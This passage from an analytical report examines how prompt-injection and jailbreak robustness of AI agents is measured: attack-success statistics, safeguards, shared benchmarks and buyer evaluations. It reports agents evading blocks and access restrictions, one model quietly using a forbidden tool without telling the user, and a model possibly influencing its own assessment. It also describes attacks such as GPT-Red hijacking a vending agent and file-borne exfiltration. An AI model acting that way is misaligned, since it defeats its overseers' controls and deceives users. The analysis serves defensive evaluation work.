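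| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03 | 7.14 | 31.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 2.25 | 0.93 | 5.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 29.7 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 3.70 | 2.0 |

Sonnet 5 did best in coding and in the browser, and Opus 5 did best on the other two tests. Mythos 5 was more than twice as robust as Sonnet 5 on Gray Swan's test, but in the browser, attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 about 32 times as often as against Sonnet 5. The Gray Swan results are therefore a poor guide for choosing a browser agent.

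A summary that covers only one surface can therefore be accurate but misleading. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic highlighted the best result yet seen on Gray Swan's benchmark. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, criticises the card for giving less prominence to weaker protection against injections than to a reassuring headline. The browser results reported by VentureBeat support this criticism, with 5.9% for the earlier Mythos Preview without safeguards and 29.7% for Mythos 5. Simula's researchers found similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and regard the pattern as common to leading developers.

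Turning off thinking has no consistent effect on security. It raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser, so a buyer needs the figure for the thinking setting its agents will use.

### What repeated attempts do to a rate

Anthropic's graphical test of Opus 4.6 produced both 17.8% and 78.6% for the same agent without safeguards. The number of attempts differs, and so does the unit. The first figure is a share of attempts, while the second is a share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. (Anthropic's later graphical tests have 14 scenarios, and 78.6% and 57.1% are exactly 11 and 8 out of 14, so the earlier test probably had 14 as well.)

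If attempts were independent, a single-attempt success rate of $p$ would rise to $1-(1-p)^k$ after $k$ attempts. This formula predicts much higher rates than developers report. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an example from November 2025, based on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The other rows use figures from the cards already mentioned. All the figures were measured without safeguards, except possibly those for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

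| Model and test | One attempt (%) | Attempts allowed | Formula (%) | Reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7 | 10 | 38 | 33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7 | 100 | 99 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan test | 3.1 | 15 | 38 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5 | 10 | 98 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical desktop | 17.8 | 200 | Almost 100 | 78.6 |
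| Claude Opus 5, graphical desktop | 0.54 | 200 | 66 | 7 |

The formula goes wrong because 3.1% is an average over easy and hard scenarios. Suppose that GPT-5.6 Sol resists every attack in 22 of the 28 scenarios in Gray Swan's test, and that each attempt in the other six succeeds with a probability of 14.5%. The average over all 28 is then 3.1%. After 15 attempts, the attacker has a 90% chance in each of the six weak scenarios but still no chance in the rest, so the overall rate is $\frac{6}{28} \times 0.90 \approx 19\%$. That is close to the reported 20.0%. The true spread is surely less tidy, but any spread lowers the result. If scenario $i$ has its own probability $p_i$, and $\bar p$ is the average over $n$ scenarios, then

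$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \le 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

With more than one attempt, the two sides are equal only if all the scenarios are equally hard. Extra attempts add nothing in a scenario where an attack has already succeeded or never will.

Opus 5's result on the graphical desktop, 0.54%, is an extreme case. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. In that scenario 7.5% of attempts succeeded, so an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. None of the 200 attempts in each of the other 13 scenarios worked. The 0.54% average therefore understates the serious risk to a company whose agents do work like the weak scenario, and it may overstate the risk to one whose agents do other work.

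The formula can also underestimate the risk if an attacker learns from each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. In the published results, differences between scenarios evidently have a larger effect than any such learning.

The relevant success rate depends on the attacker. Someone who wants one particular company's files can keep trying, so the rate after many attempts is the relevant one, although Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also make detection more likely. An attacker who plants an injection on a popular web page gets one attempt at each agent that reads it, so the expected number of successes is the number of agents times the single-attempt rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. If 10,000 agents read the page and their tasks resemble Gray Swan's scenarios, Opus 5's rate of 0.2% means about 20 hijacked agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of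 3.1% means about 310.

### Who attacks, and who keeps score

Anthropic describes its surface tests in the Opus 5 card as adaptive, but in the coding test the attacker adapted to earlier models. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, improved its attacks on those models in 40 scenarios, and Anthropic then ran the improved attacks against the newest models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The attacks may therefore suit older models better than newer ones, which could explain some of the fall from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. An attacker that started afresh on Opus 5 might do better.

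Having people attack Opus 5 directly would provide a useful check. Anthropic ran a one-week bounty in which outsiders tried to hijack Opus 4.8, but it was still setting up the equivalent for Opus 5 when it published that model's card. It promised to add the results later.

The same tests give the attacker other unusual advantages. The attacker can practise on the exact scenarios used for scoring, which someone unfamiliar with a company's systems can't do. For the browser test, Anthropic selected the 129 environments in which the agent always sees the injection, so the rates don't measure a customer's probability of a breach.

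OpenAI uses GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models by rewarding it for instructions that made them disobey their developers or operators. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol through the chat succeeded, compared with 3.77% of its indirect attacks through emails, web pages and other material an agent reads. GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in an OpenAI office, and got it to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

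OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that robustness to indirect injection attacks rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI also trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, so a model may do better on this test than against an attacker with other methods. For its jailbreak tests, in which a user tries to get forbidden help, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Reporting the injection results separately for such an attacker would show how much of the improvement carries over to attacks from sources not used in training.

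Sol had a much higher failure rate in another test in the same card. OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task in which it could come across a simulated message board, with posts urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. This is indirect prompt injection as defined here, although OpenAI lists it under communication between agents. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had designed and repeatedly revised the test to bring out this behaviour, so the 52% rate reflects both the testers' persistence and the model's weakness. A developer could truthfully quote 0.05%, 3.77% or 52% as Sol's failure rate on instructions it should have ignored.

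Scoring methods also vary. In Anthropic's browser test, a program in each environment checks whether the injection succeeded, as in AgentDojo. The developer still chooses the environments, runs the test and decides what to publish. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own assessment this way, but saw no sign that this had happened.

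Developers also retire tests when their models score close to the maximum, as Anthropic has done with Gray Swan's earlier benchmark and OpenAI with its connectors test. This is sensible, since a test is little use for comparing models that all score near the top, but customers can no longer follow one measure from the older models to the current ones.

### Safeguards that only some customers have

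Anthropic adds two kinds of safeguard outside the model. Probes inspect the results that tools return and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls before they run. In the coding test, probes reduced the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios in which any attack succeeded from 13 to 4 out of 40.

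For other models, whether the probes appear to help depends on whether successful attacks are counted by attempt or by scenario. On the graphical desktop, the probes lowered the success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11% of attempts, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded rose from 7 to 8. In coding, the rate for Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41% of attempts, while the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 8 to 11. Changes this small may be due to chance, but a developer that published only one of the two measures could report either an improvement or a decline.

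The browser figures compare Anthropic's Cowork product without any safeguards and with auto mode. Cowork always runs the probes, even with auto mode off, so neither figure reflects the minimum protection that customers get. A customer who leaves auto mode off should expect a rate between 3.70% and 0% for Opus 5, but the card doesn't report that rate. VentureBeat adds that developers who use the model through Anthropic's API get none of these safeguards, so a product's figure doesn't apply to an agent that a company builds itself.

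Anthropic describes the probes and the classifier as two layers that fail independently, since the probes inspect incoming data and the classifier inspects outgoing actions. But both could fail together, because wording that makes a harmful instruction look routine might also make the resulting action look routine. The browser results don't show how often this happens, because they cover the two layers only in combination. They also give no figure for legitimate actions that auto mode blocked, so it is unknown how much the protection interferes with legitimate use.

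The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is too optimistic. At 95% confidence, no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.3% of scenarios. Even that bound assumes the scenarios are a random sample of the work agents do, and they are a curated set. Schneier (2026) is more cautious about Anthropic's results in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He holds that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. One of his readers objected that the paper he linked as proof is about jailbreaks, and that other model designs might avoid the problem. The practical advice is the same either way, because companies have to deploy the models that exist.

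A product can also fail in a way that the card's surfaces don't cover. Days after Anthropic launched Cowork, researchers at the security company PromptArmor hid an injection in a file disguised as a harmless set of instructions for the agent. VentureBeat reports that the agent sent confidential files out through Anthropic's own web address, which the sandbox allowed. The attack worked with both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5. As in Singh and Srinivasa's upload experiment, unapproved content leaked to an approved destination.

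### A test with shared attacks

The Gray Swan test in the Opus 5 card comes closest to a comparison between developers. Gray Swan built it with several model developers, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, following the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. In 28 new scenarios, participants tried to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money. Anthropic selected 1,130 of their attacks and ran them against its own and other developers' models.

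| Model | Developer | At least one success in 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9 |

This is much better than the figures that VentureBeat compared, because all the models faced the same attacks with the same number of attempts, and the results were measured in the same unit. The gap between 2.0% and 20.0% is also too large to be explained by small differences in set-up, such as those that separated the Singapore and Korean results.

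However, Anthropic, which competes with the other developers, ran the test and published it to accompany a product. It also chose which models to include and how to configure them. It tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would make the competitors look better, so they can't explain Anthropic's lead. But the test still compares Claude models alone with products whose safeguards are unknown.

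The selection of attacks matters more. Anthropic kept those that worked on several of the models the participants had attacked. This may favour strong attacks, since Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that beat the most robust model also transferred best. But it discards attacks that exploit a weakness peculiar to one model, which someone targeting that model would look for, so a model with unusual weaknesses will look safer than it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem because it was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks, and Anthropic marks Gemini's result as not directly comparable. Staff from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic worked on the earlier competition paper, but nobody from Google did.

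OpenAI has since published results from the same family of tests, which Gray Swan ran. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Sol's rate in Anthropic's version was 20.0%. OpenAI's version used 1,810 attacks, including some from a second round of the competition in April, and OpenAI cautions that its comparison figures may come from later versions of a model. Either difference could explain why Sol's rate was seven percentage points higher in OpenAI's version.

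Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% therefore don't show that Astra is about four times as easy to attack, because the figures come from different sets of attacks and only Astra had safeguards. The safeguards should have helped Astra, and the larger set seems to have been harder, at least for Sol. The two cards don't show how these effects balance. Gray Swan already has all 1,810 attacks, and running both models on them, with and without safeguards, would settle the question.

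OpenAI's own indirect attacks also ranked its GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order from Anthropic's test. With GPT-Red as the attacker, the attack success rate was lowest against Luna (2.94%), followed by Terra (3.32%) and Sol (3.77%). In Anthropic's test, it was highest against Luna and lowest against Sol. The differences are small in OpenAI's test and large in Anthropic's, so a buyer choosing among the three for resistance to unfamiliar attacks should probably give more weight to Anthropic's. Testing every model with the same attacks makes the ranking fair for those attacks, but another attacker may produce a different ranking.

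### Policies and blocked actions

The Astra card also includes results that depend on a stated policy. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a list in the agent's instructions of actions that need the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

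| Model | Runs with an unintended outcome, no policy (%) | With the policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Sol's rate is 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. A test that leaves out the instructions customers receive would therefore exaggerate the benefit of upgrading. The policy reduced unauthorised transactions most, from 38.0% to 7.4% for Sol. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks, which stayed at a little over 4%. As in τ-bench, the policy is only text in the model's instructions, and no control enforces it.

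OpenAI also tested what agents do when blocked. In one test, a second model called Auto-review blocked an action and told the agent not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating nearly the same command, and Astra never did. In another test, the agent ran into an access error or a content restriction in the environment. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the outer safeguards that would probably have stopped many of the attempts.

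Anthropic reports that, when its own staff used Opus 5, fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses by the model) contained attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions. In one case, the model used a command-line program to fetch a web page, although its instructions forbade this, and did not tell the user.

The rate below 0.01% for Opus 5 can't be compared directly with 64% or 19% because the denominators differ. OpenAI started every run at an obstacle, while most of Anthropic's completions presumably involved none. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in one completion out of 1,000 and tries to get around it 5% of the time. Its rate over all completions would be 0.005%, which is also below 0.01%, but the same agent would score 5% in a test that starts at the obstacle.

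## Comparisons made by buyers, and proposals for a common test

Developers decide which of their test results to publish, so a company that wants to compare platforms on its own kind of work has to arrange its own comparison. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) describe how the innovation laboratory of an unnamed global bank compared ten agent platforms. They name the products, give their scores, and explain why they distrust those scores.

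### Ten platforms at a bank

Each vendor demonstrated its platform on three financial workloads. One was counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other party to a trade fails to pay. Another was answering questions from retrieved documents, and the last was automating a business process from minimal instructions. A panel of technologists, developers, subject experts and business staff rated each platform from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions:

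- reflection (whether agents find and correct their own mistakes)
- tool use
- memory and retrieval
- planning and reasoning
- coordination of several agents
- ease of use
- support for open protocols such as MCP
- quantitative performance
- evaluation and explainability

The laboratory averaged the ratings on each dimension and added the nine averages, so totals could range from 9 to 90. The table gives the totals and four of the dimensions.

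| Platform | Total | Memory | Ease of use | Protocols | Evaluation and explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O.ai | 69.2 | 7.44 | 8.00 | 7.22 | 8.44 |
| Google | 67.1 | 7.57 | 6.00 | 7.86 | 7.00 |
| Microsoft | 63.0 | 7.00 | 5.00 | 8.17 | 7.00 |
| Writer | 63.0 | 6.86 | 7.57 | 6.86 | 6.43 |
| Letta | 61.7 | 7.86 | 6.71 | 6.57 | 6.29 |
| Glean | 43.0 | 4.67 | 5.00 | 5.33 | 5.00 |
| CrewAI | 41.6 | 3.60 | 5.70 | 5.10 | 4.50 |
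| UiPath | 41.4 | 5.00 | 6.40 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| Portia AI | 37.0 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 4.67 | 2.33 |
| Squid AI | 32.0 | 3.50 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.50 |

Ali and colleagues divide the platforms into three tiers, with H2O.ai to Letta at the top, Glean to UiPath in the middle, and Portia AI and Squid AI at the bottom. They write that the gaps between tiers are far larger than the differences within them. This is true of the upper boundary, where Letta scores 18.7 points above Glean. The lower boundary is much weaker, because UiPath is only 4.4 points above Portia AI, less than the 5.0 points between Portia AI and Squid AI.

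The ratings cover what the vendors chose to show, and the laboratory's staff helped them prepare. The vendors also supplied the performance figures, and nobody attacked the agents. On credit risk, the panel judged how well a platform adapted to the subject, not whether its answers were correct.

None of the nine dimensions covers access control. Glean's documentation says its platform applies each document's original permissions to every action an agent takes, but Ali and colleagues note that the panel's ratings largely leave out this strength. A bank that mainly wanted to keep agents out of confidential files would therefore learn almost nothing from Glean's score of 43.0.

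Portia AI got the lowest mark for evaluation and explainability, although its documentation describes logs and evaluation tools made for that purpose. The vendor probably didn't demonstrate them. Telukunta and colleagues' ratings of governance tools had the opposite weakness because they relied on documentation alone.

### An alpha of 0.98

Cronbach's alpha measures how closely a set of scores rise and fall together. For $k$ dimensions, let $\sigma_d^2$ be the variance of dimension $d$ across the platforms and $\sigma_S^2$ the variance of the total score. Then

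$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_d \sigma_d^2}{\sigma_S^2}\right)$$

If the dimensions are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is zero. If platforms that do well on one dimension do well on all of them, the total varies much more, and alpha approaches 1. The bank's nine variances add up to about 26 and the variance of its totals is about 198, so alpha is $\frac{9}{8}(1 - \frac{26}{198}) \approx 0.98$.

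A high alpha is good in a school examination, where every question should test the same subject, but the bank's dimensions were supposed to measure different things. There is no obvious reason why a platform's memory should predict its support for open protocols, yet eight of the nine dimensions had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with the total. Ali and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences every separate judgement. A polished demonstration would then raise all nine marks. The exception was ease of use, which had a correlation of 0.66. The panel gave Microsoft only 5.00 on this dimension, and gave UiPath, from the middle tier, 6.40.

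Alpha can't distinguish a halo effect from other causes. Some vendors may really be better at almost everything. Ali and colleagues infer from the decimals that between three and ten people rated each vendor, so the same people can't have rated all ten. A strict panel would lower all nine of a vendor's marks together and raise alpha even if presentation influenced nobody. The laboratory didn't keep individual raters' scores, so nobody can test this explanation or calculate how well the raters agreed.

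The gap between the top five platforms and the rest accounts for much of the alpha of 0.98. Among the top five alone, the published averages give an alpha of about 0.68. Five platforms is a very small sample, and alpha tends to fall when totals are close together, but the panel seems to have made some distinctions between strong products. Letta, for example, had the highest mark for memory and the lowest total of the five.

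Ali and colleagues also recalculated the totals with different weights, in one case doubling the weights of evaluation and explainability and in another doubling the weight of ease of use. Writer overtook Microsoft, 63.7 to 61.1, when ease of use was doubled, but no platform changed tier, so Ali and colleagues conclude that the tiers are robust. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because nearly all the dimensions rank the platforms the same way, and new weights can therefore hardly change the result. If a halo effect produced the scores, the tiers are stable but reflect general impressions of the platforms.

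To reduce the effect, they propose that buyers run the demonstrations on their own systems and that specialist groups score different dimensions in separate sessions, using evidence such as execution logs. If the nine scores still rose and fell together, a real difference in quality would be a much more convincing explanation.

### Gates before scores

A weighted total lets a strength make up for a weakness, so a platform with excellent planning could beat one that enforces permissions properly. Ali and colleagues therefore propose pass-or-fail gates, which a platform must pass before its score counts. The gates cover correct authorisation, complete audit records, resistance to injection, the location of data, human approval and a minimum level of reliability. A platform that passes them all gets a score between 0 and 1:

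$$E_v = \sum_{d} w_d\,\frac{s_{v,d}-1}{9}$$

Here $s_{v,d}$ is the mark of platform $v$ on dimension $d$, and the weights $w_d$ sum to 1. The buyer chooses the platform with the highest score among those within the buyer's limits on cost and delay. With equal weights, a platform that averages 8.2 scores 0.8, and one that averages 6.4 scores 0.6. If the first fails the authorisation gate, the buyer chooses the second. The bank's comparison had no such gates and measured only capability.

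Ali and colleagues also propose that the buyer run each task several times with the model, prompts, tool descriptions and data held constant, and then run versions of the tasks that include injections and attempts to exceed the agent's permissions. Before the test, the buyer would label each tool by what it can access and whether its effects can be reversed, because a mistaken search does much less harm than a mistaken payment.

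One suggested gate allows no irreversible actions outside the agent's authority. But if an agent takes no such action in 50 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. A reported pass is therefore of little use unless the buyer also gives the number of runs and the attacks used.

Whether a platform passes also depends on the buyer. A platform that stores data only in the United States may pass at an American bank and fail at a European one. The two banks could share their capability measurements, but each would have to apply its own pass/fail requirements.

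### A frozen environment, public and private

Testers can compare results only if their test environments stay the same. *Open Security Benchmark* (Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg, 2026) describes an unchanging environment built by engineers at the security vendor Sola Security. The benchmark measures how well agents do defensive security work, not how well they resist attack. For example, an agent has to find out which former employees of a fictional company can still log in to Amazon's cloud. Much of the design would also be useful in a test of agent security.

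The company's records fill 44 database tables modelled on eight kinds of product, including AWS, Okta and GitHub. The records come in three sizes, from about 75 employees to about 2,000. The benchmark has 127 questions, each with a fixed correct answer. The date is also fixed, so "inactive for 90 days" refers to the same accounts whenever someone runs the test.

Every agent gets the same two tools. One lists the tables and columns, and the other runs a query on a disposable copy of the data. Testers can choose the model, the prompts and the software that organises the agent's work. The benchmark records every step, and every result includes the version of the data used.

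The questions and data come in packs. Anyone can run the public packs and compare the results with other results from the same version. In a private pack, a firm supplies its own data and the correct answers to the benchmark's questions, but keeps the same harness and criteria. Language models judge some of the criteria, and the firm can run these models on its own machines to keep confidential data in-house. Engelberg and colleagues keep private results out of public comparisons.

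Two firms' private results would not be comparable, but one firm could run several agents on both the public and the private packs and check whether the two rankings match. If they do, the firm has some reason to trust the public ranking in its next purchase. The paper presents the framework but no results for any agent, so it is not yet known how often the rankings agree.

A security test could not copy the whole design, because replacing a platform's tool gateway, identity system and approval steps with two standard tools would remove part of what the buyer wants to test. The tester should instead hold constant what lies behind the platform, such as the mailboxes, files and accounts. A second form of the benchmark comes closer to this. Its software imitates the vendors' own interfaces using the same frozen data, and the agent logs in with credentials and uses ordinary commands. However,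 this version is read-only, so it can't show whether an agent would delete an account or send out a file. A tester would have to add places where the agent's actions can take effect, like the receiving servers in Singh and Srinivasa's upload study.

Public data also gets into the training data of later models. Engelberg and colleagues plan to replace the fictional company from time to time, which would make memorised answers useless. They acknowledge that a developer could still tune an agent to the questions and table layout, which don't change.

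### A common list of tests

*Agent Security Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) has a much wider scope. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document and not a standard, by four people at the telecoms company China Mobile. They submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft is dated 5 July 2026 and expires on 6 January 2027, and its intended status is informational. Its file name follows the pattern for individual submissions, so the IETF's working group on benchmarking has probably not adopted it.

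The draft lists 55 metrics in four groups: the model, its interactions, its operation over time, and basic security. They include resistance to injection, sandboxing, separation of users' memories, and the storage of passwords and keys. Each metric is the percentage of test cases passed, and a case that times out counts as a failure. Testers must check both what enters the agent and what it does. Under the draft, a test that checks only one of these is incomplete. This makes it one of the few proposals that cover several control planes.

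It leaves the tester to choose the test cases, the number of attempts, the metrics and all the weights. Two worked examples show how much these choices matter. One tests OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Eykholt and colleagues also examined, and the other tests Hermes, an agent gateway.

| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics used | 16 | 38 |
| Model | 25 | 28.57 |
| Interaction | 26.68 | 7.41 |
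| Operation | 0 | 96.67 |
| Basic security | 9.53 | 91.67 |
| Total | 15.53 | 57.3 |

Only 12 metrics appear in both examples, and even these don't always measure the same thing. For "hallucination mitigation", the testers gave OpenClaw faulty download tasks but gave Hermes instructions disguised by encoding. Hermes has by far the higher total but scored 0 on indirect injection, where OpenClaw scored 66.7, so the totals would mislead a buyer worried about injected web pages.

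The arithmetic also contains mistakes. OpenClaw scored zero on both of its model metrics, so its average for that group should be 0, not 25, and its total should be 9.78. Chen, one of the draft's four authors, gives a third total, 9.09, for the same version of OpenClaw in *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, a set of slides for the IETF's 126th meeting. The weights stated in the slides add up to 102%. All three totals fall in the high-risk band, which runs from 0 to 60, so the mistakes don't change the classification.

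Hermes is close enough to the limit for the choice of weights to matter. Moving five percentage points of weight from interaction to operation would raise its total from 57.3 to 61.8, which is in the medium-risk band. The draft also bars any agent with a high-risk defect from that band, a rule that works like one of Ali and colleagues' gates. Without this rule, Hermes could offset its failure in every case of indirect injection with good records and labels.

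The draft also requires testers to physically isolate the test environment from production and to use only synthetic attacks without working exploits. This reduces the risk of incidents like those of July 2026, but the test can't show whether a working exploit would get through a real sandbox.

A shared laboratory could remove some of this freedom by running the same test cases on every platform. The ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* mentions a testbed for agents, built by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, that covers protocols, benchmarks, collaboration and security.

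### Secret attacks

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes benchmarks, leaves its testers far less freedom. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how well language models resist jailbreaks (attempts to get forbidden help). The benchmark covers only models that answer a single typed prompt. It excludes agents and tools, so it doesn't test platforms, but it shows what a tightly controlled comparison involves.

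The benchmark has 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. Eight open-weight models received them in plain form and again after rewriting with known jailbreak techniques. The same set of automated judges scored both versions. The main result is the resilience gap:

$$RG = NVR_{\text{baseline}} - NVR_{\text{attack}}$$

$NVR$ is the share of responses that do not violate the benchmark's safety standard. On average, attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. Few of the models were close to that average. The three smaller ones had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the mean for the five larger ones must be close to zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues think these models may be robust, may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or may have refused because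 the prompts looked like jailbreaks.

The gap can mislead if reported without the baseline. A model whose unsafe responses rise from 2% to 12% has a gap of 10 points, while one that goes from 30% to 35% has a gap of 5 points but is less safe in both conditions. Testing under both conditions is still a good idea, and Singh and Srinivasa did this for agents by running the same attacks with and without controls.

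Maple and colleagues keep the attack prompts and code secret, along with the judges' models, instructions and thresholds. They don't want to give attackers a ready-made collection or let developers train on the test. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the material under controlled conditions, but everyone else has to trust MLCommons and its reviewers. A tester could publish attacks once a new release of the test has replaced them, so that outsiders could check old results, but some of those attacks would probably still work on models in use.

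They also withheld each model's results for individual kinds of harm. Their judges make more errors than the project's target allows, and they did not want to publish such sensitive figures without a proper margin of error.

### What another tester needs to know

Testers can get opposite results even with the same requests and the same models. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight jailbreak methods on three small models with 50 harmful requests. Like Maple and colleagues, they tested models that had no tools.

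One method translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, the highest rate of the eight methods. When a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing, the method succeeded in 4 of 150 cases, the lowest rate. The reason was clear for the Vicuna model, where 31 of the 50 final responses just translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

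Changing the number of attempts reversed another ranking. A method that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and one that wraps the request in layers of fiction succeeded on 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then gave the fiction method five attempts instead of one, and cut the rewriting method from five parallel searches to one. With these changes, the fiction method succeeded on 66% of requests and the rewriting method on 16%.

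Repeating requests had an effect even without a jailbreak. Llama 2 received each plain request 100 times, and every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase. The language-model judge classified 50% of the requests as successful attacks, while an informal manual check found about 42%.

They use these results to list what a tester should publish. The middle column of the table summarises their list, and the right-hand column adds what a platform test would need, judging by the experiments on agents.

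| Item | For a model | For an agent platform, also |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The criterion, the score threshold, and whether the rate counts responses or requests | Whether success means a proposed call, a completed call or an observed effect |
| Attacker | Limits on responses, number of parallel searches, stopping rule, helper models and access to the target | Whether the attacker could practise in the same environment |
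| Target | The model and its generation settings | Versions of the harness and platform, tool descriptions, identities and permissions |
| Judge | Version, instructions, choice of responses, and checks against human labels | How the tester observed effects, and how many known effects the detector missed |
| Baseline | The plain request with the same number of attempts | The task without an injection, and the attack without controls |
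| Test set | The requests and how the tester chose them | The data, the written policy and the rules that enforce it |
| Variation | Results from repeating the whole test | Runs left out, with reasons |

The test record should include both the written policy and the enforced rules because they may not match. If a tester publishes only the policy "reports may go to approved partners", someone repeating the test might write a rule that checks only the partner's address, when the original rule also checked the file.

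Many firms won't publish their permissions and policies in full. They could give the complete record to an auditor, as MLCommons does with its attacks, and publish a digital fingerprint of each file. Engelberg and colleagues identify the versions of their data with a similar label, calculated from the contents. A fingerprint lets an auditor confirm that two tests used exactly the same policy, without revealing the policy itself.

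### Logs, updates and permission to publish

Testers can tell which control stopped an action, and on whose authority the agent acted, only if the logs have the right fields. The IETF draft specifies session and user identifiers and timestamps to the millisecond. When several agents work together, the logs must also show which agent made a decision and what instruction triggered it. The draft has no field for the policy in force or the rule that allowed an action. Suppose a gateway allows a forbidden upload an hour after an administrator changed the policy. Unless the log records the policy version, a tester can't tell whether the gateway misapplied the new rule or was still using the old one.

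Even with better logs, testers would still need to observe an agent's effects. In the draft's test of OpenClaw, the testers entered a sample access key and captured the network traffic. The screen displayed a refusal, but the key had already gone to the gateway and into the model's context.

Platforms also change while buyers are comparing them, every month according to Ali and colleagues. Microsoft showed the bank a fragmented set of tools, which it has since combined into one framework. CrewAI's lowest score was 3.60, for memory, but it released a new memory system after the comparison. The bank's scores for both vendors therefore describe versions that customers can no longer buy.

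Ali and colleagues recommend keeping the same version throughout a test and repeating the test when the version changes. A customer can do this with software it runs itself, but on a hosted service the vendor controls the updates. A tester can reduce the effect of updates on the comparison by alternating between platforms throughout the test period, instead of finishing one before starting the next. Repeating a small set of unchanged tasks at the beginning and end would reveal large changes, but not small ones.

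Vendors can also stay out of a comparison. LangChain declined the bank's invitation, though Ali and colleagues point out that a buyer could still test LangChain's open-source framework independently. That may be harder with a closed product. MLCommons follows a policy that lets a provider decline publication of its results if its licence or terms of use prohibit benchmarking. None of the eight models had such terms, but all were open-weight. If a similar policy applied to commercial platforms, vendors with poor results would have the most reason to refuse publication, and the published rankings would make the market look safer than it is.
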